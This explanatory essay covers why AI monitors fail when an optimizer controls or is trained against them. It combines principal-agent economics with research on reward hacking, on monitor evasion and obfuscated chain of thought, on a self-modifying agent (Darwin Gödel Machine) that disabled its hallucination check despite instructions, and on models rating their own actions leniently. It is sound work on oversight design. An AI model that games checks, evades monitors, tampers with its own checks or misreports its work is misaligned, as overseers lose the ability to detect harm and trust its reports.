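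Cutting review to 10% also lowers the number of reported incidents from 160 to 16, although the agent is no safer. Dividing by the number of conversations reviewed corrects for this, since 160 in a million and 16 in 100,000 are both 0.016%. But this works only if the monitor reviews a random sample. Suppose 400,000 of the million conversations are simple questions about delivery times, and only 10 of the 200 harmful conversations are among them. If the tuner uses all 100,000 reviews on these questions, the monitor will catch about two harmful conversations, and the reported rate will fall to 0.002%.

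### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists have studied the same problem in people. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills much better than curiosity or creative thinking, so critics expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

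Suppose that one team at the invented company both tunes the agent and oversees it. The team puts effort t₁ into tuning, which the company can measure, and effort t₂ into oversight, which it cannot. The company pays a fixed wage β plus a bonus α for each unit of measured tuning:

pay = α(t₁ + ε) + β

Here ε is random measurement error. The team picks t₁ and t₂ to get the best balance of pay, effort and risk. If the team would do some of both tasks anyway, and there is no measurement error, the best bonus for the company to offer is

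α = B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ is the value to the company of one more unit of tuning, B₂ is the value of one more unit of oversight, and k is the amount of oversight the team drops for each extra unit of tuning. In other words, the bonus should equal the value of the extra tuning minus the value of the oversight it displaces. If an hour of tuning is worth $100 and displaces half an hour of oversight worth $160 an hour, the right bonus is $20. If the oversight is worth $200 an hour, the right bonus is zero. Measurement error reduces a positive bonus further, because it makes the team's pay depend on luck.

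When the two kinds of work are equally tiring and the team can swap one for the other freely, even a small bonus for tuning moves every hour into tuning, because an hour of oversight takes the same effort and earns nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They use this to explain why home-remodeling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. The homeowner cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would lead the contractor to neglect them.

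A fixed wage works only because people will do some work without a bonus, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume. An automatic tuner, however, can't choose between prompts without a score. So the company can curb a human team's overeagerness by paying it a fixed salary, but it needs a different remedy for software.

In their model of job design, an employer divides many small tasks between two workers with identical abilities. Sharing a task is wasteful because both workers then bear the risk of errors in measuring it. The best division gives one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong bonuses, and the other worker the tasks that are hardest to measure, with weak bonuses. The employer can then reward measurable work strongly without drawing effort away from the rest. By the same reasoning, the tuner at the invented company would keep cost, speed and completed tasks, and a salaried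 team would take over oversight. This reasoning doesn't depend on the salaried team being more honest or more skilled than the tuner.

Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that the model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide work. A factory worker who hurries makes worse parts, and the employer can't assign the speed to one person and the quality to another. An AI agent's replies have the same problem. A separate team can check whether a reply was careful, but the agent has to take that care in the same reply that the tuner is trying to make shorter and cheaper.

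The model fits some evidence about companies. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, when each person's sales were hard to measure. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, discusses public agencies, which also pursue several goals, some of them unmeasurable. Neither case involves software, but the model's central step is that effort moves toward whatever raises the reward, and this is, if anything, more reliable for an optimizer than for a salesperson.

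### Paying people to disagree

A salaried oversight team has no reason to neglect oversight for tuning, but it also has little reason to search hard. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) analyzed how to motivate a search for evidence that may point in opposite directions, comparing one impartial investigator with two partisans who each argue for one side.

Their model also applies to the alarm threshold. Suppose the company will raise the threshold if it sees evidence that false alarms are wasting money, and lower it if it sees evidence that the monitor is missing harm. If it sees both kinds of evidence or neither, it leaves the threshold alone. Searching for either kind costs the investigator K and succeeds with probability x. The company can base the investigator's pay only on its final decision.

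An impartial investigator who searches on both sides may find evidence on both. The company then leaves the threshold alone, just as it would have if the investigator had done nothing, so the company cannot reward the extra work. Suppose it pays w whenever the threshold changes. Searching both sides brings the investigator 2x(1 − x)w − 2K on average, and searching one side brings xw − K. The investigator will search both sides only if

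w ≥ K / [x(1 − 2x)]

With K = $1,000 and x = 0.3, w must be at least $8,333, and the company pays $3,500 on average for $2,000 worth of searching. If x is 0.5 or more, no payment is large enough. The investigator also has a reason to hide half of any conflicting evidence, because hiding it would lead to a change and earn the payment.

With two advocates, the company pays each one only when that advocate's side wins. An advocate whose opponent is also searching wins with probability x(1 − x), so w only needs to be K / [x(1 − x)], or $4,762. The company's average payment falls to $2,000, which just covers the cost of the searches. A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, extends the analysis to contracts that can also reward the information itself, and again finds that partisans cost less than impartial experts, especially when they argue opposite sides.

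This is a reason for an AI deployment to have one program or team look for wasteful alarms, another look for missed harm, and someone else decide. It is less persuasive where the company can verify each finding and pay for it directly, since the trouble with the impartial investigator came from tying pay to the decision. The two sides also need comparable resources. Suppose good evidence is equally common on both sides, but the well-funded tuner finds its evidence 60% of the time and the auditor only 20%. The company will then raise the threshold in 48% of cases and lower it in 8%.

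### When the inspector makes a deal

Dividing the work doesn't guarantee that the two sides will remain opponents. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) considered a factory owner who hires an inspector to sample a worker's output for faulty pieces. The owner sees that the pieces arrive but cannot base pay on their quality. An inspector who earns a fixed wage and has no private dealings with the worker has no reason to lie, so the owner learns everything the inspector knows.

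If the worker can secretly reward the inspector, both gain when the inspector reports fewer faults and they share the worker's extra earnings. In this example, the owner can no longer get useful information from the inspector at any price, and might as well not hire one. Tirole expected most such rewards to take forms other than money. He drew on the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of the French tobacco monopoly, where foremen usually sided with their workers and it was hard to get accurate information from them.

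In a combined arrangement, the tuner controls both the work and the inspection, so it doesn't need to make a deal with an inspector. Tirole's model is more useful as a warning about roles that are separate in name only. Suppose the invented company buys its monitor from an outside vendor, but the tuning department decides each year whether to renew the contract. The vendor then has a reason to raise few alarms, and renewal is the hidden reward, even if nobody mentions it.

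*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an inspector who misreports a finding from one who accepts a reward to stop looking. An AI system that cuts the review share is like the second inspector, and it leaves no false statement for a later auditor to find. In the paper's extension of Tirole's model, the employer can ignore deals to stop looking if inspection is likely to produce information cheaply.

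The factory owner in Tirole's example can recover some control by tying the inspector's pay to another measure related to quality. The invented company could use complaints that customers send to an address the tuning department doesn't control. Tirole also argued that long relationships make deals easier to sustain, and suggested that this helps explain why organizations use consulting firms and move civil servants between posts. But when auditors are replaced regularly, each new one has to learn how the system works.

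### When one decision-maker does better

Tirole describes a special case in which hidden deals do no damage. If the outcome is a sum of money that everyone can observe, and the inspector doesn't mind risk, the owner can take a fixed payment and let the inspector keep the remaining profit or loss. The inspector then gains nothing by covering up bad work. For the invented company, the equivalent is setting φ at 100%. A tuner that bears the full $300 for every missed harm compares $22,000 with $48,000 and keeps full review, even if it completely controls the monitor.

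A separate monitoring team may do worse than this tuner because it can block justified cuts to oversight. Suppose the monitor's false-positive rate rises to 3%. Full review then costs about $62,000 a month and averts only $48,000 of harm. The tuner would correctly switch the monitor off or look for a better one. A team that gets credit for catching harm but doesn't bear the cost of false alarms would keep it running. Something similar happens if the agent improves until only 80 conversations a month are harmful. Full review at the original false-positive rate then still costs $22,000 but averts only $19,200 of harm.

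The price of a harm is hard to set. Full review is worth its cost only if a missed harmful conversation costs more than about $137. If the tuning department estimates that cost at $130, a tuner that counts every harm will still switch review off. Putting a full price on harm therefore moves the conflict of interest to whoever estimates the price, and a customer's lost privacy or a wrongly refused refund has no market price to check the estimate against. This approach works best for harms with a direct dollar cost, such as an excessive refund.

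Combining the jobs can also give overseers better information. An engineer who tunes the agent knows which instruction changed last week and which requests the agent handles badly. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, studied a chief executive whose board of directors both advises and monitors. The board gives better advice if the executive shares information, but an informed board also interferes more. An independent board monitors more strictly, so the executive may tell it less, and shareholders can be better off with a friendlier board.

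This is a serious objection to keeping auditors at a distance from engineers, but it is weaker where software does the tuning, because a program that logs every prompt change produces the same log for a strict auditor as for a lenient one. The log won't contain an engineer's unwritten suspicion that the agent has started approving odd refunds, and a strict auditor might never hear about it. But the auditor can have the log and regular conversations with the engineers without the tuner having any control over the audit.

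Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula also covers the case where one job makes the other easier. If reading failed conversations to tune the agent makes oversight easier, k is negative, and the company should pay more for tuning than it would otherwise. With the earlier figures, if each hour of tuning leads to an extra quarter of an hour of oversight, the right bonus is $140 instead of $100. Reading and diagnosing failures probably helps oversight in this way, but choosing how many conversations to review doesn't, because every dollar the tuner saves there is cut from oversight.

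### Safety as a constraint

A company can set a limit on harm instead of putting a price on each harmful conversation, and tell the optimizer to do as well as it can within that limit. No saving then justifies going over the limit. Suppose the invented company tells its tuner to maximize performance while keeping reported incidents to no more than 50 a month.

With full review, the monitor reports 160 harmful conversations a month, which is over the limit, so the tuner has to change something. It could improve the agent until only 62 conversations a month are harmful, of which the monitor would catch about 50. Or it could cut the share of conversations reviewed to 31%. The monitor would again catch about 50, but another 150 harmful conversations would go unnoticed. The second option is easier, and it scores better on cost because it saves the company about $15,000 a month on review. If the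 tuner already counts most of the harm, this limit is worse than having none, because without it the tuner would have kept full review.

A constraint protects against a bad trade-off between safety and cost, but it doesn't correct a bad measurement. The company wants few harmful conversations, but its rule limits the number reported, which depends on the review share and the alarm threshold as well as the agent's behavior. An optimizer that controls those two settings can lower the reported number without reducing the true number.

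Limiting the settings works better. The company could require the monitor to review every conversation at a fixed threshold and bar the tuner from changing the coverage or the threshold. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that such prohibitions can substitute for incentives where an employer has trouble measuring performance. They give the example of offices that ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a rule limiting calls to 2% of working hours. In their model, an employer should sometimes ban a valuable personal activity because the employee would spend too much time on it. A tuner's edits to the threshold may be similar. Some would be improvements, but separating them from the harmful edits could take more effort than the improvements are worth.

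Someone outside the tuner's control still has to check that the settings have the intended effect. Reading a random 10,000 conversations would cost $20,000 at $2 each and would turn up about two harmful ones, too few to tell whether the monitor is catching 80% or 30%. It would be cheaper for the auditor to insert 100 staged harmful conversations into the month's traffic and count the alarms. The monitor should flag about 80 of them under full review and about 25 with review at 31%. The tuner must not be able to recognize the staged conversations, or it could send those for review and skip others.

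Even with every setting fixed, the tuner can lower Ĥ by changing the agent's prompts if the new wording makes the monitor classify a forbidden refund as routine.

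## What happens to a monitor when the AI is optimized against it?

The invented company's tuner keeps the prompts that score best. If alarms lower the score, it will favor prompts that raise few alarms, even if it can't change the monitor's settings. Some of these prompts make the agent behave better. Others raised few alarms in testing by chance, or lead the agent to write conversations that the monitor misjudges. The score alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

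### The best of 200 equal prompts

Luck can produce a misleading result even if the optimizer learns nothing. Suppose the tuner writes 200 versions of the agent's prompts, every version truly fails in 5% of conversations, and the company scores each version on 400 test conversations. A typical version fails in 20 of them, but chance moves the count up or down. The standard error, which measures how far chance usually moves the failure rate, is

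√(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 1.09 percentage points

If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 200 scores will average about 2.75 standard errors below the mean. Since 5 − 2.75 × 1.09 ≈ 2, the winning version will appear to fail about 2% of the time. The company would conclude that tuning had more than halved the failure rate, although every version is equally good. On 400 new conversations, the winner would fail about 5% of the time.

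The error shrinks with fewer versions or more conversations. The best of 10 versions would appear to fail 3.3% of the time, and the best of 200 versions scored on 10,000 conversations would appear to fail 4.4% of the time. The error also shrinks if the versions fail on the same difficult conversations, as variations on one prompt probably would. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best of 200 would appear to fail about 2.9% of the time. The error is therefore modest for engineers who try ten prompts a month, but larger for an automatic tuner that might try 200 overnight.

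The simplest remedy is to test the winning version on held-out conversations. But once the tuner has used the result to write its next 200 versions, those conversations are no longer a held-out test for the new versions.

### A holdout that can be reused

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large this effect can be. They generated 20,000 records of pure noise, each with 10,000 measurements and a randomly chosen label, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout. No method can predict such labels more than 50% of the time. They then imitated a common routine, in which an analyst finds measurements that seem related to the label, keeps the ones the holdout confirms, and combines them into a predictor. With 500 measurements, the predictor scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout. The holdout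 score was inflated because the analyst had already used that data to choose the measurements.

Their solution is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout and limits what the analyst can learn. At the invented company, it would work like this:

1. The tuner submits a new version of the prompts with its failure rate on the tuner's own test conversations, say 2%.
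2. Thresholdout computes the version's failure rate on the hidden conversations, say 5%.
3. It compares the gap between the two rates with a threshold, say two percentage points, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
4. If the gap is below the threshold, Thresholdout returns the tuner's own figure. The tuner learns only that the figure held up.
5. If the gap is above the threshold, as it is here, Thresholdout returns the hidden figure with some random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
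6. When the budget reaches zero, Thresholdout stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing much about any single record. The noise prevents the tuner from using a series of answers to infer how individual hidden conversations turned out.

When Dwork and colleagues repeated the noise experiment with Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout, and the reported accuracy was within about four percentage points of the true accuracy. In another test, they gave 20 of the measurements a weak but real relationship to the label, and the analyst still found a good predictor.

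They also proved that the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as few of the submitted results fail the check. The number of failures it can tolerate grows at most with the square of the holdout's size, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) later tried to remove. An optimizer that submits mostly lucky results will therefore reach the limit on failures quickly.

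The proof's requirements are also far too conservative to use directly. For 200 versions, a tolerance of five percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formula requires about six million hidden conversations. Even then, the tolerance is as large as the failure rate. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments than the proof requires. A company that copied those settings would have good evidence that the method helps, but would not have the proof's guarantee.

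Thresholdout is a strict version of a rule about which findings an optimizer may receive. It protects against lucky results, which don't repeat on hidden conversations, but not against a grader that makes the same mistake every time. If the monitor grading the hidden conversations regularly mistakes one kind of forbidden refund for a routine one, prompts that lead to that kind of refund will score well on any number of new samples.

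### Penalizing what the monitor flags

Researchers have studied these repeated errors mainly in *reinforcement learning*. In this kind of training, a model produces several responses to a task, a program gives each a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. Developers can include a monitor by subtracting points whenever it flags a response. Training then favors any change that avoids a flag, whether the behavior improved or the monitor's accuracy fell. The second outcome is called *monitor evasion*.

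An early experiment monitored a model's *chain of thought*, the text that many models write before they answer. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had a language model check another model's chain of thought for signs of reward hacking, and penalized those signs during training. The penalized model could keep hacking while its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. The experiment showed that this kind of evasion can happen, but not what makes it more or less likely.

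Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied that question in three tasks with flawed rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and didn't prompt it to exploit the flaws or train it on examples of doing so.

| Task | What the designers want | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | A program that passes the tests | A loophole in the grading lets some wrong programs count as correct |
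| Medical chat | An answer that agrees with a physician's | A wrong answer earns half credit if it agrees with the patient's own suggestion |
| Biography | An accurate, detailed and well-written paragraph | Detail counts double, so invented facts raise the score |

Each experiment ran ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training data. The model wrote no chain of thought for the monitors to read. One monitor, a probe, used the model's internal activity instead. The other, a judge, was a much larger language model that scored each response from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking. In the coding task, a flagged response lost as many points as a correct solution earned.

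Before training, the judge classified 86% of sample coding responses correctly and caught 67% of the hacks, while the probe classified 76% correctly and caught 51%. When either was used as a penalty, most training runs still ended in reward hacking. The model trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and the model trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both solved far fewer than a model trained without the loophole.

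Wong and colleagues then replaced the realistic monitors with simulated ones. They randomly flipped some of the true labels so that the simulated monitors were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The 90% and 70% monitors matched or beat the probe and the judge at both suppressing hacking and preserving performance, even though the probe and the judge had each scored above 70% before training.

### Why patterned errors matter more than average accuracy

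The rewards in the coding task explain most of this result. A program that runs earns 0.5 points, a program that counts as correct earns another 3, and a flagged response loses 3. A successful hack therefore earns 3.5 points before any penalty. If a monitor with random errors catches 90% of hacks, the average reward for hacking is

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

When hacking began to spread, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. The same monitor wrongly flags 10% of them, so their average reward is

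0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

These are the values of 0.8 and about 1.25 that Wong and colleagues report. Honest work pays better, so training favors it.

A hypothetical monitor could have the same accuracy but make patterned errors. Suppose it always catches a common kind of hack, which makes up nine in ten hacks, and never catches a rare kind, which makes up the rest. Before the AI is trained against it, this monitor also catches 90% of hacks, so an ordinary accuracy test would give both monitors the same score.

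| Response | Share flagged | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any hack, random errors | 90% | 0.8 |
| Common kind of hack, patterned errors | 100% | 0.5 |
| Rare kind of hack, patterned errors | 0% | 3.5 |
| Honest attempt, either monitor | 10% | 1.25 |

If the monitor's errors are random, every kind of hack earns 0.8, so the optimizer has no pattern to exploit. If the errors are patterned, the rare hack earns nearly three times as much as honest work, and training makes it more common. Once every hack is of the rare kind, the same monitor catches none of them, because its 90% accuracy applied to the mix of responses the model gave earlier.

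By the same arithmetic, when a monitor is right 70% of the time and its errors are random, hacking earns 1.4 and honest work earns 0.65, so training should still favor hacking. The monitor would have to be right about 82.5% of the time for the two rewards to be equal. The 70% monitor probably did about as well as the realistic monitors only because they became much less accurate during training.

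In the three runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. Three other judges, which had played no part in the training, scored the same responses, and their accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. This common-mode failure is separate from any tendency of a model to favor its own work. It means that a company can't assume a second judge will catch what optimization against the first has hidden. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better instructions might have stayed more accurate.

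Judges' accuracy before training poorly predicted which would remain reliable during training. On the sample responses, the judge GLM 5.1 was right 85.2% of the time and the original judge 85.7%. But the model solved 19.4% of the test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the monitor, compared with 12.7% after training with the original judge. Letting judges reason before scoring raised one judge's accuracy at the end of training and lowered another's.

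Wong and colleagues could distinguish two ways of evading the probe by running it on both the trained model's and the original model's internal activity for the same text. A hack that the probe misses in both models falls into an existing blind spot, while one it misses only in the trained model shows that training has changed the internal activity. Evasion through blind spots came first in every probe run, and the internal changes followed once hacking was already common. An ordinary penalty was enough to produce those changes, even though the training process received only the resulting reward and had no direct access to the probe's workings.

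In one run that is especially worrying for an auditor, a very sensitive probe prevented reward hacking completely, so every flag it raised was a false alarm. The flags almost disappeared during training, which looked like an improvement. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on known hacks, the share it detected had fallen from 89% to 48%. A company in this position would have few alarms and no misconduct, but its monitor would have lost nearly half its ability to detect hacks. It would discover this only by retesting the monitor on known bad cases after the optimization, as the invented company could do with its staged conversations.

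### Penalties that worked better

Training against a monitor can still reduce hacking. Wong and colleagues varied how strongly the monitor affected the reward, and found that stronger penalties suppressed more hacking, while weak or rare ones did not suppress it at all. But stronger penalties were also associated with larger changes in internal activity. In the most extreme setting, which used a double-weight penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up producing useless answers that avoided the penalty.

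They also tried *screening*, which excludes flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them. Screening with probes prevented the changes in internal activity, although hacking still emerged through existing blind spots. Screening with judges brought no benefit. Even with perfectly accurate labels, hacking emerged in four of ten runs, because training gave the model no signal that the removed responses were bad and continued to reward similar ones.

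Making the problems easier reduced hacking even without a monitor. Every unmonitored run ended in hacking on the standard problems, which the untrained model solved about 20% of the time, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time. Honest attempts succeeded more often on the easier set, so training rewarded them more often.

Wong and colleagues then combined several of these lessons in the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more, added easier problems, and used either a more capable judge or a probe with screening. In medical chat, the improved probe cut the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, and the improved judge cut it by 23.2. Both reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the flaw. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and not at all with the judge.

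In the biography task, the original judge had no effect on hacking, while the improved judge reduced it by 86.2 percentage points, to zero. The improved probe reduced it by only nine points. Even with the improved judge, only about 32% of the model's factual claims were correct, compared with 11% after unmonitored training and 49% after training with a sound reward.

These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about. A company that doesn't know what its agent will exploit would find it harder to choose a threshold or confirm that a penalty had worked. Still, the results are good evidence that design matters. They also bear on who should control the design. Lowering the threshold was one of the two changes that most helped the judge succeed with biographies, and the invented company's tuner saves money by raising it.

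### An agent that disabled a check

In these training experiments, the monitor stayed the same while the model's behavior changed. An optimizer with broader access can also damage the monitor. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In each round, the system picks an earlier version of the agent, generally favoring versions with high scores and few descendants. That version reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its code. The system then scores the new version on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. The agent's tools and procedures change, but the underlying language model stays the same.

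After 80 rounds, the agent's score on one set of programming tasks rose from 20% to 50%. On another set, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Much of the gain seems to be real improvement, because the best agent from the first set of tasks solved 28.9% of the second, which it had never seen, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the system a safety goal. The agent's language model sometimes reported the results of using a tool, such as running a test, when it hadn't used the tool. They scored each version of the agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided these hallucinations, and hid the code that computed the score. Over 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 by reducing the hallucinations. Another reached 2.0 after two modifications, one of which stopped the check from working while the hallucinations continued. The agent made that change despite an instruction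 not to touch the part of its code that the check relied on.

This single case shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often. Zhang and colleagues report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when they left the checking code visible, but they don't give rates. Hiding the code therefore helped but wasn't enough, because the agent could still change the records that the check depended on.

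Access controls that keep an agent from editing its own logs can prevent this failure, but they would not have helped Wong and colleagues, whose model could not tamper with the monitors. So a company needs to protect both the check and the records it uses, and to keep measuring whether the check still works on the agent's latest behavior.

Zhang and colleagues ran the agent in an isolated environment with time limits, and didn't let it change how versions were chosen and archived. The archive can also be used to trace a suspicious score to the modification that caused it. They suggest exploring an unmodifiable component that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. Some other designs give the agent more freedom. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the later system Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

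### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Keeping the monitor out of the reward removes the direct pressure to evade it, but the monitor can still become less useful. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on three tasks with deliberately wrong rewards and no monitor. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the reward went to responses that exceeded it. By the end of training, the models hacked the reward in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for models trained with the right reward. Their chains of thought mostly kept discussing the task as stated, and a monitor that read them flagged only 18% of the hacking responses on average.

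Using separate systems to optimize and audit would not have prevented this, since the optimizer had no contact with a monitor. It happened because the reward differed from the instructions, and an optimizer tuned for speed or cost could have a similar mismatch.

Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They had a language model compare varied responses from training with the rewards they received and describe what the reward seemed to favor. They then added this description to the task instructions and retrained the model. The models began to discuss the real reward in their reasoning, and scores for how well a monitor could detect the problem rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method doesn't require anyone to know the flaw in advance, but the training still rewards hacking.

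Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, went further and made informative reasoning the goal of a separate stage of training. For each task, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The training then measures how much more likely an answer is after its own chain of thought than after the whole group of them. Leaving out an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward is

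log(probability of the answer after its own reasoning) − log(average probability of the answer after all the reasonings)

If the model would give the same answer whatever reasoning it wrote, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is zero. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. Reasoning that strongly predicts the answer therefore scores well, whether the answer is good or bad.

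The model could also raise this score by inventing a private code, in which harmless-looking sentences stand for particular answers. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalizing the model when the same reasoning starts to lead to different answers. They also concentrate the training on the least informative chains of thought, so that a good average can't hide a few useless ones. The training doesn't use any monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

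They tested the method on models whose reasoning had already become less informative. One was a coding model they had trained against a monitor. Another was a customer-support model that had learned from documents about concealment and monitoring to deny product defects, though its training did not directly penalize its reasoning.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding responses that hacked the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% |
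| Hacks that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Support responses that denied a real defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The share of responses that were both bad and undetected, which is the product of these rates, fell from about 85% to 17% for the coding model and from about 34% to under 2% for the support model. The coding monitor's false-positive rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty on changed meanings, the monitor caught more hacks, 54.5%, but its false-positive rate was 20.1%.

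Some of the improvement came from better behavior instead of better reporting. Anwar and colleagues distinguish *revelation*, in which the model behaves the same way but discloses it in its reasoning, from *replacement*, in which both the reasoning and the behavior change. The share of the coding model's programs that were truly correct rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mostly through replacement.

The method also partly reversed the damage done by other kinds of optimization. When Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write shorter chains of thought, which saves money, its reasoning became less complete and harder to follow. On a set of science questions, their method recovered 56.3% of this loss and kept 80.2% of the savings. An optimizer can therefore cut costs nearly as much and still give the monitor better evidence.

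Another test used a model that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether the final answer would be safe. One monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 60.5% to 70.2% on one benchmark and by smaller amounts on the others. Unsafe behavior fell on two benchmarks and rose slightly on the third, from 21.9% to 22.8%.

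These results are encouraging, but most come from models that researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would carry over to naturally occurring failures in stronger agents, or survive later training that again optimizes the model against the monitor.

### A visible record and a clean report

The experiments with good and bad outcomes differ in whether the optimizer is rewarded when violations become harder to detect. Suppose new prompts leave the invented company's original 2,000 bad conversations a month in place, but the monitor now catches 900 of them instead of 1,600. A tuner scored on a *clean report*, meaning few alarms, is rewarded as if there were 700 fewer problems. A tuner scored on *visibility*, meaning how well someone can tell from the records what the agent did, loses points because the share of violations caught has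 fallen from 80% to 45%.

Visibility is harder to measure than the number of alarms, which is already in the log. Estimating the share of violations caught takes staged conversations or a random sample that people have read. In earlier research that Anwar and colleagues cite, rewarding a model directly for a monitor's accuracy also produced only limited and inconsistent gains. They suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict may give the model too little guidance on how to change its reasoning. Their method needs no verdicts because it rewards any reasoning that helps predict the answer.

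An agent can record its actions openly and still cause harm. If it recorded all 2,000 forbidden refunds, it would have a perfect visibility score, but customers or the company would still bear the cost. The company needs a separate measure of harm. Reducing that measure is a legitimate goal for the tuner as long as the tuner can't affect how the company finds the harm.

Optimizers can game a visibility score too. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning, although they found no meaningful increase in one model's ability to control what its reasoning revealed. If the invented company rewards its tuner for catching staged violations, the tuner may find prompts that make those violations obvious but leave real ones as hard to detect as before. Someone outside the tuner's control would have to check for this, using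 new cases and a monitor the tuner has never been scored against.

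## Can a model reliably audit itself or a similar model?

The invented company's cheapest monitor would be the agent itself. At the end of each conversation, the company would ask the agent whether the refund it had just issued was allowed. The extra question costs little because the model has already processed the conversation, so a tuner scored on cost would be more likely to choose this monitor. A new session of the same model costs more, and a different model or a human reviewer may cost more still. But the agent may judge its own work poorly, even if nobody has trained it to evade the check and nobody profits from a lenient answer.

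### The same action, judged in two places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten language models to rate actions for risk or correctness. They kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared in the conversation, which consists of alternating turns by a user and the model. They used three formats:

- **Fresh context:** the action appears in the user's turn of a new session.
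- **Previous turn:** the action appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

*Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the action's place in the conversation implies that the model took it. This differs from a preference for the model's own style, because the action is worded the same whether or not it appears to be the model's.

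In the clearest test, models wrote patches (small changes to a program's code) for real software problems and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Automated tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues measured the ratings by *AUROC*, the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case as worse than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The ratings therefore put a random failing patch and a random working one in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in a fresh context, and 11 times in 100 when the model rated its patch in the same reply.

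The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working patches, which made the two harder to tell apart. If every rating had risen equally, the company could have corrected for it by moving the alarm threshold, but no threshold can correct for an uneven rise like this one.

In another test, the researchers added comments to the code that looked like maintainers' notes but asked for insecure programming practices. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed this advice. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Ratings moved sharply in the other direction only a fifth to a tenth as often.

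Telling the model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. When the researchers presented patches in a fresh context and attributed them to the model itself, another model or nobody in particular, average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The bias therefore seems to come from the structure of the conversation, not from being told who wrote the code. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated risky code didn't consistently reduce the bias.

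*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fixed a mistake in text from an outside source but failed to fix the identical mistake in their own output. The benchmark's measure of this blind spot averaged 64.5%.

A company can remedy self-attribution bias by copying the finished transcript into a new session and asking for the rating there. It can keep using the same model, so fixing this part of the problem doesn't require a second supplier or even a second team.

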